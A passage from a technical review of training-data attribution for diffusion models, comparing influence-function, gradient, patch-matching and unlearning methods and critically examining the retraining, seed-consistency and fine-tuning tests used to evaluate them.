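Liu and colleagues define almost the same measurement in a way that covers more kinds of model. They start from the score function, which a diffusion model follows from one noise level to the next as it generates a picture. A training image can therefore affect the result only by changing this function. They define influence as the expected squared difference between the score functions of the original and retrained models, at noisy versions of the query:

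$$\tau(z) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\Big[\,w_t\,\big\lVert F_\theta(x_t, t) - F_{\theta\setminus z}(x_t, t)\big\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network's output, which may be the predicted noise, the predicted clean image or a velocity, depending on the kind of diffusion model. The weight $w_t$ converts differences in output into differences in score. For a model that predicts noise, the measure is DAS's squared difference with a weight for each noise level. Lin and colleagues derived the DAS measure from the probabilities in Ho and colleagues' version of diffusion, which newer models don't always follow.

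Turning the definition into a usable formula, which Liu and colleagues call TID, takes four approximations:

1. Replace the retrained model's output with a straight-line estimate, $F_\theta + J\,\Delta\theta_z$, where $\Delta\theta_z$ is the change in the parameters after removing $z$.
2. Replace the output, which has thousands of values, with their sum. The gradient of this sum, $g$, takes a single backward pass.
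3. Estimate the change in the parameters with a Newton step,

$$\Delta\theta_z \approx -\frac{r_z}{1-h_z}\;G^{-1} g(z), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big]$$

where $r_z$ is the model's total prediction error on the training image and $h_z$ is the image's leverage.

4. Drop the factor $r_z/(1-h_z)$, which hardly affects the ranking in their tests, and scale the gradients in each layer to the same length. They drop $w_t$ as well, because after this scaling every noise level already contributes on a common scale.

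For a query $q$, this leaves

$$\tau(z) \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\Big[\big(g(q)^{\top}\,G^{-1}\,g(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

The formula no longer contains the true noise or the training loss. Up to a constant factor, $g$ is the gradient of the average output, one of the substitutes that Zheng and colleagues tried but could not justify. The two methods still differ in how they approximate curvature, scale the gradients and draw the noise. TID also squares the result for each draw before averaging.

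Summing the output values brings back a problem that the definition was meant to avoid. In the two-pixel example, the predictions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the same sum, so the sum doesn't show the change. Liu and colleagues still found that the sum gave better attributions than either the squared size or the denoising loss.

### Do some noise levels work better than others?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found another case in which measuring a different quantity from the one being predicted gave better predictions. For changes in the ELBO, the gradient of the denoising loss gave a higher LDS than the gradient of the ELBO. The same was true for changes in the log-probability. The curvature can't be responsible this time, because they used the same curvature matrix and training gradients with each measurement.

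The ELBO and the loss consist of the same terms, one for each noise level, with different weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore tried to predict the change in the loss at each level from the gradient at every other level. Gradients at higher noise levels were generally good predictors of changes at lower ones, and sometimes clearly better than the gradient at the lower level itself. This fits the result for the ELBO, which puts most of its weight on the lowest levels, but it doesn't explain why gradients at those levels are such poor predictors.

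Noise levels can also distort attributions. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, found that the gradient of the loss can be much longer at some noise levels than at others. They used TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020), which follows the training process and doesn't use a Hessian. At several points during training, TracIn takes the inner product of the gradient on a training image and the gradient on the query, multiplies it by the step size, and adds up the results. To replay training faithfully, Xie and colleagues computed each training image's gradient at the noise level that the training program had randomly picked for it.

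An inner product grows with the length of both vectors, so a training image whose randomly drawn noise level gives a long gradient will seem influential for almost any query. To measure the effect, Xie and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 artworks and chose 500 that had almost no influence on a query. They recomputed the influence of each at the noise level where its gradient was longest. On average, these images moved 4,287 places in the ranking by size of influence, so the random draw of a noise level could make an irrelevant artwork look important.

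Their correction, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides each gradient by its length:

$$\mathrm{ReTrac}(z, q) = \sum_{k} \eta_k\;\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{g_{k,j}(q)}{\lVert g_{k,j}(q)\rVert}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{g_k(z)}{\lVert g_k(z)\rVert}$$

where $k$ runs over the saved versions of the model, $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $j$ runs over $M$ combinations of noise level and noise draw for the query. Only the directions of the gradients now matter.

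In one test, Xie and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. Without the correction, zeros often appeared among the top influences on pictures of aeroplanes, and the method identified aeroplanes less reliably than a random choice would. With the correction, it traced both kinds of picture to the right source. They also checked how often different queries returned the same training images. For 16 queries to a model trained on CelebA, 31% of the images in the top-ten lists were distinct without the correction and 96% with it. On Tiny ImageNet, a varied collection of small photographs, the correction raised the figure from 59% to 90%.

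But more varied lists are not necessarily more accurate, because sixteen lists of images chosen at random from 100,000 would hardly overlap either. Some training images may also in fact affect many outputs, and dividing by the length of the gradient hides this. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, which did involve retraining, two methods that rescale influence in a similar way scored no better than TRAK. But Liu and colleagues got worse attributions when they restored the lengths of the gradients.

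The strength of the bias probably depends on the model and the method, since Bettencourt and colleagues saw little sign of it in their video generator. Mlodozeniec and colleagues average each training image's gradient over many noise levels, so the result doesn't depend on which single level happens to be drawn. But if gradients are much larger at some noise levels, those levels will still dominate the average.

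### Predicting the picture itself

All these measurements reduce the output to a single number. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, object that this makes distinct changes inside the network look alike, so they compare how its internal activity develops throughout generation. Scarvelis and Solomon also avoid using a single number, by predicting how every pixel of the finished picture would change.

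To get from their formula for the ideal score function to the finished picture, they follow the half-finished picture $z_s$ from noise to image and keep track of $\psi_s$, the rate at which it would change as the chosen images gain weight $\eta$ in the training data:

$$\frac{d\psi_s}{ds} = \frac{\partial v_s}{\partial \eta}(z_s) + J_s(z_s)\,\psi_s$$

Here $v_s$ is the velocity, the direction and speed at which the model is changing the picture at time $s$, and $J_s$ contains the derivatives of the velocity with respect to the pixels. At the start, $\psi$ is zero because both models begin from the same noise. The first term on the right is the direct effect of the chosen images at this step, given by the formula for the score function. The second is the effect of changes from earlier steps. Suppose that changes from earlier steps have made one pixel 0.02 brighter and that the next step enlarges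 differences there by 10%. The pixel will then be 0.022 brighter, plus whatever the chosen images add at that step.

For one set of training images, the calculation costs about as much as generating a picture and computing its log-probability along the way.

Scarvelis and Solomon tested the predictions by adding data. They trained one model on faces from CelebA and another on handwritten digits. They then retrained each on a mixture in which new images had a weight of 10%: photographs that matched the description "a photo of an old man" for the faces, and characters from computer fonts for the digits. The median correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the generated pictures was 0.46 for faces and 0.31 for digits. A simpler method, which matched each generated picture with images from the new training data and predicted a change toward them, reached 0.04 and 0.15. When they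 instead fine-tuned the original models on the new images alone, the correlations for their method rose to 0.66 and 0.51, compared with 0.34 and 0.42 for the simpler method.

These correlations are only moderate, and they are for large changes to the training data. Correlation also measures only whether a prediction has the right pattern, not whether it has the right size. The approach is better suited to estimating what a given group of images contributed than to searching a whole training set, because each image or group needs its own calculation along the path. Ranking the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for a single query would take 50,000 calculations. It would also require choosing a measurement, since predicted changes to a picture can be ranked only after each is reduced to a number.

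## How well do the estimates predict what retraining does?

Influence functions are meant to predict the effect of retraining without doing it, so testing them requires retraining models small enough to make this practical. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained hundreds of diffusion models and compared the estimates with changes in the denoising loss. Liu and colleagues used a newer test that measures changes in the generated image. In both studies, the estimates did better than chance but predicted only part of what retraining does. Their results support different versions of the method.

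### Predicting the loss after removing half of the data

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' method, K-FAC influence, combines the GGN, the EK-FAC approximation and the gradient of the ordinary denoising loss. To compute its LDS, they drew 100 random halves of CIFAR-2 and 100 of CIFAR-10, and trained five models with different seeds on each half. For ArtBench-10 they drew 50 halves. They measured the denoising loss on images that the original model had generated, using 5,000 noise draws per measurement to keep random error in the loss small.

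These are the results with the best damping value for each method:

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TRAK | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| D-TRAK | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| K-FAC influence | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| One retrained model | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

K-FAC influence scored higher than the other estimates on all three datasets, with standard errors of only about 0.01. Its lead was much larger without tuned damping. With default values it still scored 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16, while D-TRAK scored 0.01 or less on every dataset and TRAK always scored below 0.08.

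Even so, a score of 0.23 is low. If the predicted and actual values are roughly normally distributed, the method is right about 58% of the time when picking which of two retrained models has the higher loss on the query, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The last row of the table shows how much of this is the fault of the test. Here the team predicted the average loss of the five models trained on each half by training one more model on the same half and measuring its loss. This is as direct as a prediction can be, yet it reached only 0.41 on CIFAR-10, because the extra model has its own seed noise. It isn't an upper limit, though. If $\lambda$ is again the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, the expected correlation between one model and the average of five others is

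$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/5)}}$$

A score of 0.41 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 2.8. A method that predicted the effect of each subset perfectly, with no seed noise of its own, would score about 0.80. The same calculation gives about 0.85 for CIFAR-2 and 0.63 for ArtBench-10. These figures are rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations, while the scores are averages over many queries. But they suggest that the estimates miss most of the predictable effect of removing data, and that noise in the test accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

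The results differ for the ELBO, the bound on the log-probability that puts most of its weight on low noise levels. On CIFAR-10, K-FAC influence scored 0.10 with the gradient of the ELBO and 0.15 with the gradient of the denoising loss. The second score almost matches the 0.16 of a single retrained model, but mainly because a single retrained model predicts the ELBO poorly. The choice of training images changes the ELBO far less than the random seed does. On CIFAR-2, where the choice of images has a larger effect, the three scores were 0.14, 0.27 and 0.44.

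These numbers are not comparable with LDS results from other papers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained their models for much longer than Zheng and colleagues had, because they found that the earlier recipe stopped before the loss had converged at some noise levels. In the previous section's comparison by Lin and colleagues, DAS scored 0.24 on CIFAR-10. That is slightly higher than the score for K-FAC influence here, but it doesn't show that DAS is better. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did not test DAS, which came out at about the same time as their paper.

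### Removing the images at the top of the list

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained models without the images that each method ranked highest for a query. These are the average rises in the denoising loss on the query, in thousandths:

| Data removed | Random images | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, 2% (100 images) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-2, 10% (500 images) | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
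| CIFAR-10, 2% (1,000 images) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% (5,000 images) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Every method did better than random removal in every row. The paper concludes that K-FAC influence consistently picks more influential images than the alternatives, but the results are too uncertain to support this. D-TRAK did as well or slightly better on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-2, K-FAC influence led D-TRAK by at most 0.7, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 if the two methods' errors are independent. The standard errors are large because the test used only five queries per dataset. Under the same assumption, K-FAC influence beats random removal by more than two standard errors only when 10% of CIFAR-2 is removed.

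Removing 100 random images from CIFAR-2 raised the loss almost two-thirds as much as removing the 100 that K-FAC influence ranked highest. So most of the rise after removing a method's top images may not depend on which images were removed.

### Predictions with the wrong sign

The loss on a generated image nearly always rises after retraining, whichever training images are removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues plotted the predicted changes in loss against the actual ones for 50 generated images from CIFAR-2 and 50 from CIFAR-10, after removing random halves of the training data. K-FAC influence predicted that the loss would fall about as often as it would rise, but it rose in the great majority of cases. The mismatch was even worse at the lowest noise levels, and on CIFAR-2 the losses at levels 1, 50 and 100 rose every time. By level 500 the pattern had mostly disappeared.

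The even split between rises and falls follows from the formula. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training images add up to zero, so their estimated influences on any query do too. If the formula predicts that removing one half of the training set will raise the query's loss by some amount, it must predict that removing the other half will lower it by the same amount.

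We can see the problem in the one-parameter model from earlier, which was trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 and has its optimum at 4. The query is at 5, so the original loss is 1.

| Points removed | Predicted optimum | Retrained optimum | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 2.75 | 1.50 | +2.50 | +11.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 5.25 | 6.50 | −2.50 | +1.25 |

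Removing training examples 1 and 2 moves the optimum towards the query, as predicted, but the optimum overshoots and ends up further away than it started. The loss goes up in both cases. The straight-line approximation can't represent this because it leaves out the squared term, which is never negative.

The estimates are especially prone to this error when the query is a generated image. The original model produced the image, so its loss on that image is likely to be unusually low, and almost any change to the model will then raise the loss. In the toy model, a query at exactly 4 would be the model's own output. The gradient of the loss there is zero, so the formula would predict no change, but every retrained model with a different optimum would have a higher loss on that query.

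Shorter training could also cause part of the rise. The CIFAR-10 model trained for 160,000 steps on the full dataset, but the models trained on half of the data had only 80,000 steps, so that each image came up equally often. Shorter training can't explain all of it, because in the test that removed the top-ranked images, the retrained models had the same number of steps as the original, and removing even 2% of CIFAR-2 at random still raised the loss.

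The LDS doesn't detect this failure because it compares only rankings. Adding the same amount to every actual change wouldn't change their ranking, and the toy example's two predictions are in the right order. But the sign matters to anyone who wants to know whether an image helped or hindered the model in producing a picture. If an image's K-FAC influence is negative, removing it together with similar images may well raise the loss instead of lowering it.

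K-FAC influence also tended to predict changes that were too large. This is the opposite of the error in the toy model and of the error that Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found for supervised models in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that their approximation of the curvature may be the cause, or that diffusion models may learn nearly the same distribution from different subsets of the data, which would make the actual changes unusually small.

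On CIFAR-2, the estimates became less accurate when the change to the training data was smaller, even though a straight line should fit a smaller change better. The team tested this by keeping all the images and halving the weight of a random subset instead of removing it. For the loss at noise levels up to about 200, predictions made with the correct gradient failed completely. Gradients at higher noise levels produced a strong but negative correlation with these losses, so they ranked the retrained models in roughly the reverse order. The actual losses of the retrained models showed the same odd pattern, tending to rise at one noise level when they fell at another. Nobody has explained this, but it shows that the errors don't come only from applying a local approximation to changes that are too large.

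### Generating the picture again from the same noise

The tests so far judge a method by the denoising loss, which is itself only a stand-in for what the model generates. The seed-consistency test, which Serrà and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the pictures instead. It relies on their observation that models retrained after random removals generate almost the same picture from the same starting noise. Liu and colleagues ran it like this:

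1. Train a model on the full dataset and generate 20 pictures.
2. For each picture, take the 2% of training images that a method ranks highest. Remove all the images that appear on any of the 20 lists.
3. Retrain the model from scratch on the rest, with the same seed as before.
4. Generate the 20 pictures again from the same starting noise and measure how similar each one is to the original.
5. Compare these similarities with those obtained after removing random images.

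They repeated the whole procedure with six seeds and measured similarity in four ways: SSIM, which compares the structure of two images; LPIPS, which uses the internal features of an image classifier; SSCD, which detects copied images; and CLIP, which compares content.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a picture changes more after the method's images are removed than another does after random ones are removed. For example, suppose the similarities to the originals are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 after the method's removals, and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 after random ones. The method's picture is less similar in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A method that does no better than random removal scores 0.5, and one whose removals always cause a bigger change scores 1.

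Liu and colleagues compared their gradient method, TID, with six others. The scores are averages over the four similarity measures. MS-COCO, the set of captioned photographs, has about 118,000 images here.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
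| MUCS (unlearning) | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE (a distilled version of TID) | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TID did better than the two older gradient methods on all three datasets. Its lead over DAS is more than three standard errors on ArtBench-10. On the other two datasets it is about one and a half, which is suggestive but could be partly luck. The comparison leaves out K-FAC influence, which did best in the LDS tests, so its performance here is unknown.

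CLIP and DINO, which compare images without using the model, also scored above 0.5. Image similarity is therefore somewhat predictive of influence, and on MS-COCO it is almost as predictive as D-TRAK or DAS. One possible reason is that the MS-COCO model receives its captions as CLIP vectors, so it learns to associate images that are similar under CLIP with similar prompts.

The choice of similarity measure can also change how the methods rank. When the team measured changes on MS-COCO with CLIP alone, DINO scored 0.811 and CLIP 0.799, both ahead of TID's 0.788. These differences are well within the margin of error, but they suggest that a method does better when its way of measuring resemblance is close to the test's way of measuring change.

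The methods also removed different amounts of data. Twenty lists of 2% each would cover 40% of the training set if they didn't overlap, but some images appear on several lists. On ArtBench-10, CLIP's lists together covered 20.7% of the training set, against 28.5% for TID and 33.2% for random lists. This puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because larger removals cause larger changes. For TIDE on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.784 when the lists contained 1% of the images to 0.938 when they contained 5%. The amount removed doesn't explain TID's lead over DAS on ArtBench-10, since DAS removed 28.6%.

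The AUC can also be high when the pictures haven't changed much. After TID's removals on ArtBench-10, the average similarity between old and new pictures fell by 19.3%, compared with 2% to 3% for random removals. That difference is easy to detect, so the AUC is close to 0.9. But the new pictures still resembled the originals, even though the model had lost more than a quarter of its training data, chosen because it was supposed to matter most.

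Looking at the top-ranked images is no substitute for this kind of test, because even methods with no access to the model, such as CLIP and DINO, can find plausible images. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method in the comparison returned skateboarding scenes. The methods differed more at the bottom of the ranking. CLIP put posters full of text there and DINO put pictures of food, both of which look like opposites of the query. TID ranked images with little visual content lowest, such as dim night scenes or, for ArtBench-10, sparse line drawings.

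### Why did TID do better?

To find out which parts of TID matter, Liu and colleagues changed one part at a time and repeated the test on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| TID | 0.835 |
| Gradient of the squared size of the output | 0.814 |
| Gradient of the denoising loss | 0.757 |
| Separate noise draws for each image | 0.758 |
| Gradient lengths kept | 0.783 |
| Prediction error restored | 0.832 |
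| Prediction error and leverage restored | 0.838 |
| Sampled GGN instead of the empirical Fisher | 0.792 |

TID's predictions worsened most when it went back to the denoising loss or drew separate noise for each image. With the denoising loss, TID falls to about the level of DAS. This supports the argument that a method for explaining pictures should measure changes in the model's output rather than in its loss. However, TID builds its curvature matrix from the same kind of gradient that it compares, so switching to the denoising loss probably changed the matrix too, which makes the evidence less clear.

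The two correction terms from the derivation, by contrast, made almost no difference. One of them, leverage, improved the estimates considerably in Rubinstein and Hopkins's tests on classifiers, but those tests checked the size of each effect as well as the order. The seed-consistency test depends only on which images are in the top 2%, so a correction that mostly changes the sizes will hardly affect the result.

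In TID, switching to the GGN for curvature lowered the AUC from 0.835 to 0.792. This is the most surprising result, because there is a good theoretical argument for the GGN over the empirical Fisher, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it worked slightly better in practice.

Some of this disagreement is about terminology. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use "empirical Fisher" to mean a matrix built from gradients of the loss, each multiplied by itself. TID instead builds its matrix $G$ from gradients of the sum of the network's outputs. For a model whose single output is this sum, with a squared-error loss, the GGN is exactly $2G$. TID's matrix is therefore already a Gauss-Newton matrix for the simplified model whose output TID compares.

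The sampled GGN multiplies the outputs by random numbers before adding them up, which gives the curvature for each output separately. Suppose a change in the parameters makes one pixel of the prediction brighter by 1 and another darker by 1. The squared change is 2 under the full GGN but 0 under TID's matrix, because the sum stays the same. A score that depends only on the sum may work best with a matrix that also depends only on the sum. If so, the result doesn't contradict the theoretical argument, which was about predicting changes in the loss of the full model.

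The studies also differ in other ways that could matter:

- The LDS depends on the scores of all the training images, while the seed-consistency test uses only the top 2%.
- Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested a convolutional network that predicts the noise. Liu and colleagues used a transformer of about 100 million parameters that predicts the clean image.
- K-FAC influence uses hardly any damping. TID adds 10% of the average eigenvalue to each of the two small matrices in K-FAC, which makes the exact form of the curvature less important and may suit one matrix better than the other.

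Chance may also explain part of the difference. TID's score on CIFAR-10 has a standard error of 0.027, and switching to the GGN lowered the score by 0.043. If the versions share the same six seeds, the comparison between them is probably more precise than that standard error suggests, but the experiments used only one dataset. Testing K-FAC influence for seed consistency and TID on the LDS would show how much the results depend on the test and how much on the method. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to prefer either matrix for every purpose.

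### Fine-tuned models with a known source

Researchers can test an attribution method without retraining if they already know where a picture came from. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Sheng-Yu Wang et al., 2023) creates pictures with a known source by fine-tuning. It takes a large, trained text-to-image model and trains it a little more on an exemplar, which can be an image of one object or a few works in one style. It then generates new pictures of that object or in that style. The exemplar must have influenced these pictures, because the model would not have changed without it. The method passes if it ranks the exemplar above many other images. TrueMuse (2026) applies the idea to music.

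Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining, so it can be repeated for thousands of exemplars. It also works with models of realistic size, whereas the retraining tests used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, or models for a single collection of artworks. Wang and colleagues also used the generated pictures as training data to adjust the image features of networks such as CLIP and DINO. This brought the features of generated pictures closer to those of their exemplars, which made similarity search better at finding the source.

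But the influence in these tests is unusual. During fine-tuning, the model is trained repeatedly on a handful of images just before it generates the query. An ordinary training set contains millions of images, and the model may have been trained on each one only a few times, long before training ended. A method could easily detect the influence of the fine-tuning images and still miss the influence of an ordinary training image.

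The test also favours methods based on resemblance. Fine-tuning on an exemplar makes the model produce images that look like it, so the correct answer is nearly always an image that resembles the query. But other training images also affect the output. If someone fine-tunes a model on photographs of their cat and asks for the cat on a beach, the beach comes from images in the original training set. The test counts those images as wrong answers, although the picture would have been different without them.

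### Matching patches without using the model

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, by Yutian Zhao and colleagues, describes a method that compares small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training images, at several scales, without using the model. In their experiments, it came close to the gradient-based methods and did much better than earlier methods based only on images. This result casts doubt on the idea that a model's gradient reveals how it uses its training data, because methods that use the gradient should then do much better than methods that don't.

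The method starts from the ideal score function, the one that Scarvelis and Solomon differentiate. With a fixed set of training images, the best possible guess at the clean version of a noisy image $x_t$ is a weighted average of all of them, with weights

$$w_n \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_n\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

A training image gets more weight the closer it is to the noisy image, after allowing for the noise level. Suppose there are only two training images, at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the noisy image, and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. In this ideal model, the weight directly measures how much each training image contributes to a generation step.

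A model that followed this formula for whole images would only reproduce its training set. Real diffusion models make new images by combining parts of different training images, such as a patch of sky from one and a wheel from another. Comparing patches allows for this. That may be why the patch method does so much better than CLIP, which reduces each image to a single vector.

The optimistic interpretation of the result is that small diffusion models build images largely from local patches, so a good measure of resemblance between patches is also a good measure of influence. Resemblance and influence would then be more closely related than comparisons of whole images suggested, at least on datasets of this kind.

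The less flattering interpretation is that the gradient methods are easy to match because they perform poorly. On CIFAR-10, the best of them captured only a small part of what was predictable about the loss, so another method can match it without capturing much. Two methods can also have similar scores while getting different things right. The gradients may contain a lot of information about the particular model that current formulas don't extract.

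Whichever interpretation is right, a patch comparison gives the same answer for every model trained on the same images, so it can't explain why two such models behave differently. It also can't find the influence of an image that shares no visible patch with the query, such as one from which the model learned about perspective. It is still a good baseline, because a gradient method that can't beat it hasn't been shown to extract any information from the model. Liu and colleagues cite the patch method, but the only approaches that ignore the model they compared with TID were CLIP and DINO, so it isn't known how much of TID's advantage would remain against a patch comparison.

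### What the tests leave out

None of the retraining tests answers the question an artist would ask, which is what the model would produce without any of their works. The LDS removes a random half of the images, so about half of any artist's works stay in. If an artist has 20 works in the training set, the chance that a random half contains none of them is about one in a million. A method could therefore have an excellent LDS even if nobody has checked its predictions for the case where all of an artist's works are missing.

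Tests that remove the top-ranked images check whether those images matter, but not whether the method missed others that matter more. They only require the list to be better than a random one, so a method that found a third of the important images and filled the rest of its list with irrelevant ones could pass easily.

Another problem with the seed-consistency test is that all 20 queries share one retrained model. On CIFAR-10, TID's list for any one query made up about a fifteenth of the removed images. When a picture changes, the cause may be the removal of its own list or of the other 19. A method could therefore do well by picking images that broadly affect everything the model generates, without identifying those that particularly influenced any one picture.

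Every picture in a fine-tuning test has a particular source. These tests therefore can't show whether a method would also attribute a picture to one source with high confidence when the picture doesn't depend on any single image or artist.

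## Can attribution run on models and datasets of commercial size?

The retraining tests used training sets of at most about 118,000 images, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned web images. An attribution method can scale in one respect but not another. The number of parameters determines the length of each gradient, and the number of training images determines how many gradients or losses the method must compute. The number of queries limits how much of that work is practical to repeat for each query.

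### Compressing gradients with two billion entries

Lin, Lao and Zhao (2024), in *DMin*, tackled the number of parameters. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has about 2 billion, so a single gradient takes up about 7.5 gigabytes. DMin scores a training image $z$ by how closely its gradients line up with those of the query $q$:

$$\tau(z) \propto \sum_t \frac{g_t(q)^{\top} g_t(z)}{\lVert g_t(q)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(z)\rVert}$$

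where $g_t$ is the gradient of the denoising loss at noise level $t$. The formula leaves out the inverse Hessian, so DMin is closer to TracIn than to an influence function.

To make the gradients small enough to store, DMin replaces the usual random projection with a simpler procedure:

1. Add zeros to the end of the gradient until its length is a multiple of $v$, the number of values to keep.
2. Shuffle the entries into a random order.
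3. Flip the sign of each entry with a probability of one half.
4. Cut the result into $v$ groups of equal size and add up each group.

The order and the signs are random but the same for every gradient. Suppose a gradient is $(3, 1, -2, 4, 0, 2)$ and we want to keep two values. Shuffling might give $(4, -2, 0, 3, 2, 1)$, and flipping signs might turn this into $(4, 2, 0, 3, -2, 1)$. Adding up each group of three then gives 6 and 2.

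Inner products stay roughly right because the products of mismatched entries have random signs and tend to cancel. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error with 4,096 values is about 1/64. A full projection matrix of that size would take 29 terabytes, while the order and the signs take less than 8 gigabytes.

DMin then builds a search index, a graph that links each training image's compressed gradients to similar ones. A search follows the links to gradients closer and closer to the query's, so it doesn't have to compare the query with every training image.

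Lin, Lao and Zhao tested attribution on Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on 9,288 captioned images from six collections. Two of their three models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the gradients have fewer entries. For the third, they used the gradients of all the parameters in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They computed these gradients at five noise levels per image and compressed them from 339 terabytes to 726 megabytes. Searching the index for the top five images took 0.009 seconds.

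The supplement to the 2026 version of *DMin* is inconsistent about whether this third model was fine-tuned. One passage describes it as running without any fine-tuning, but a table lists its learning rate and number of training epochs. Its outputs can be attributed to the 9,288 images only if it was trained on them.

DMin therefore handles a large model but not a large training set. Computing the gradients for the full model took 330 GPU-hours, or about two minutes per image. At that rate, 400 million images would take 14 million GPU-hours, even though the compressed gradients would fit in about 32 terabytes. The search time of 0.009 seconds probably excludes computing the query's gradients, which would take another two minutes at the same rate.

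The index does not include the images that Stable Diffusion 3 was originally trained on. DMin can therefore identify only which fine-tuning images most influenced a generated picture, even if the original training influenced it more.

### Making a model forget the picture

Unlearning-based attribution avoids storing gradients. It fine-tunes a model to forget a generated image and scores each training image by how much its loss changes, which takes one fine-tuning run per generated image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. They started from the reverse idea, unlearning a training image and checking whether the model gets worse at the generated one, but that would take a separate run for every training image.

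Simply raising the loss on the query would make the model forget unrelated things too. Their method, attribution by unlearning (AbU), therefore penalises changes to parameters that matter for the training data. One step of it changes the parameters to

$$\theta_{-q} = \theta^* + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, q)$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which stands in for the Hessian, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The score of a training image is the change in its loss:

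$$\tau(z) = \ell(\theta_{-q}, z) - \ell(\theta^*, z) \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, z)^{\top} F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, q)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side is the influence formula, with the denoising loss on the query as the measurement. The two gradients can swap roles because the curvature matrix is symmetric, which makes the product the same in either order.

We can check this in the one-parameter model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, with its optimum at 4 and a query at 5. The gradient on the query is $-2$ and the Hessian is 2, so unlearning the query moves the parameter by $-0.25$, to 3.75. The losses on the four training points change by $-1.44$, $-0.94$, $-0.44$ and $+3.06$. The influence formula predicted that removing each point would change the query loss by $-1.5$, $-1$, $-0.5$ and $+3$. The results differ slightly because unlearning uses the actual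 change in each training point's loss, while the influence formula uses a linear approximation. But removing the 10 actually changes the query loss by $+8$, so unlearning underestimates the effect about as much as the influence function does.

With unlearning, the training images need only forward passes through the network, which take less computation and memory than gradients. But very little of the work can be reused for the next query. Unlike a training image's gradient, its loss after unlearning depends on which image the model has forgotten, so each query requires a new unlearned model and another pass through the training set.

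AbU approximates the Fisher matrix by its diagonal and changes only the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces the diagonal approximation with EK-FAC and calls the resulting method AbU+. On the MS-COCO photographs, AbU+ takes a single step with $\alpha = 0.01$. This changes the model so little that AbU+ is close to an ordinary influence estimate for the key and value weights. Each query takes 2.28 hours on one A100 GPU.

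### A more forceful way to unlearn

MUCS, the unlearning method of Serrà and colleagues, departs further from influence functions. It keeps training a copy of the model on the real data while raising the loss on the query, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[\ell(\theta, x_n)\big] \;-\; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\min\big(\ell_{t,\epsilon}(\theta, q),\; \ell_{\text{null}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_{t,\epsilon}$ is the loss for one noise draw, and $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of a network with random parameters. With the cap, raising the loss on the query above that of an untrained network does not improve the objective. Unlearning stops when the loss on the query reaches 95% of $\ell_{\text{null}}$, which took 109 steps on average for MS-COCO.

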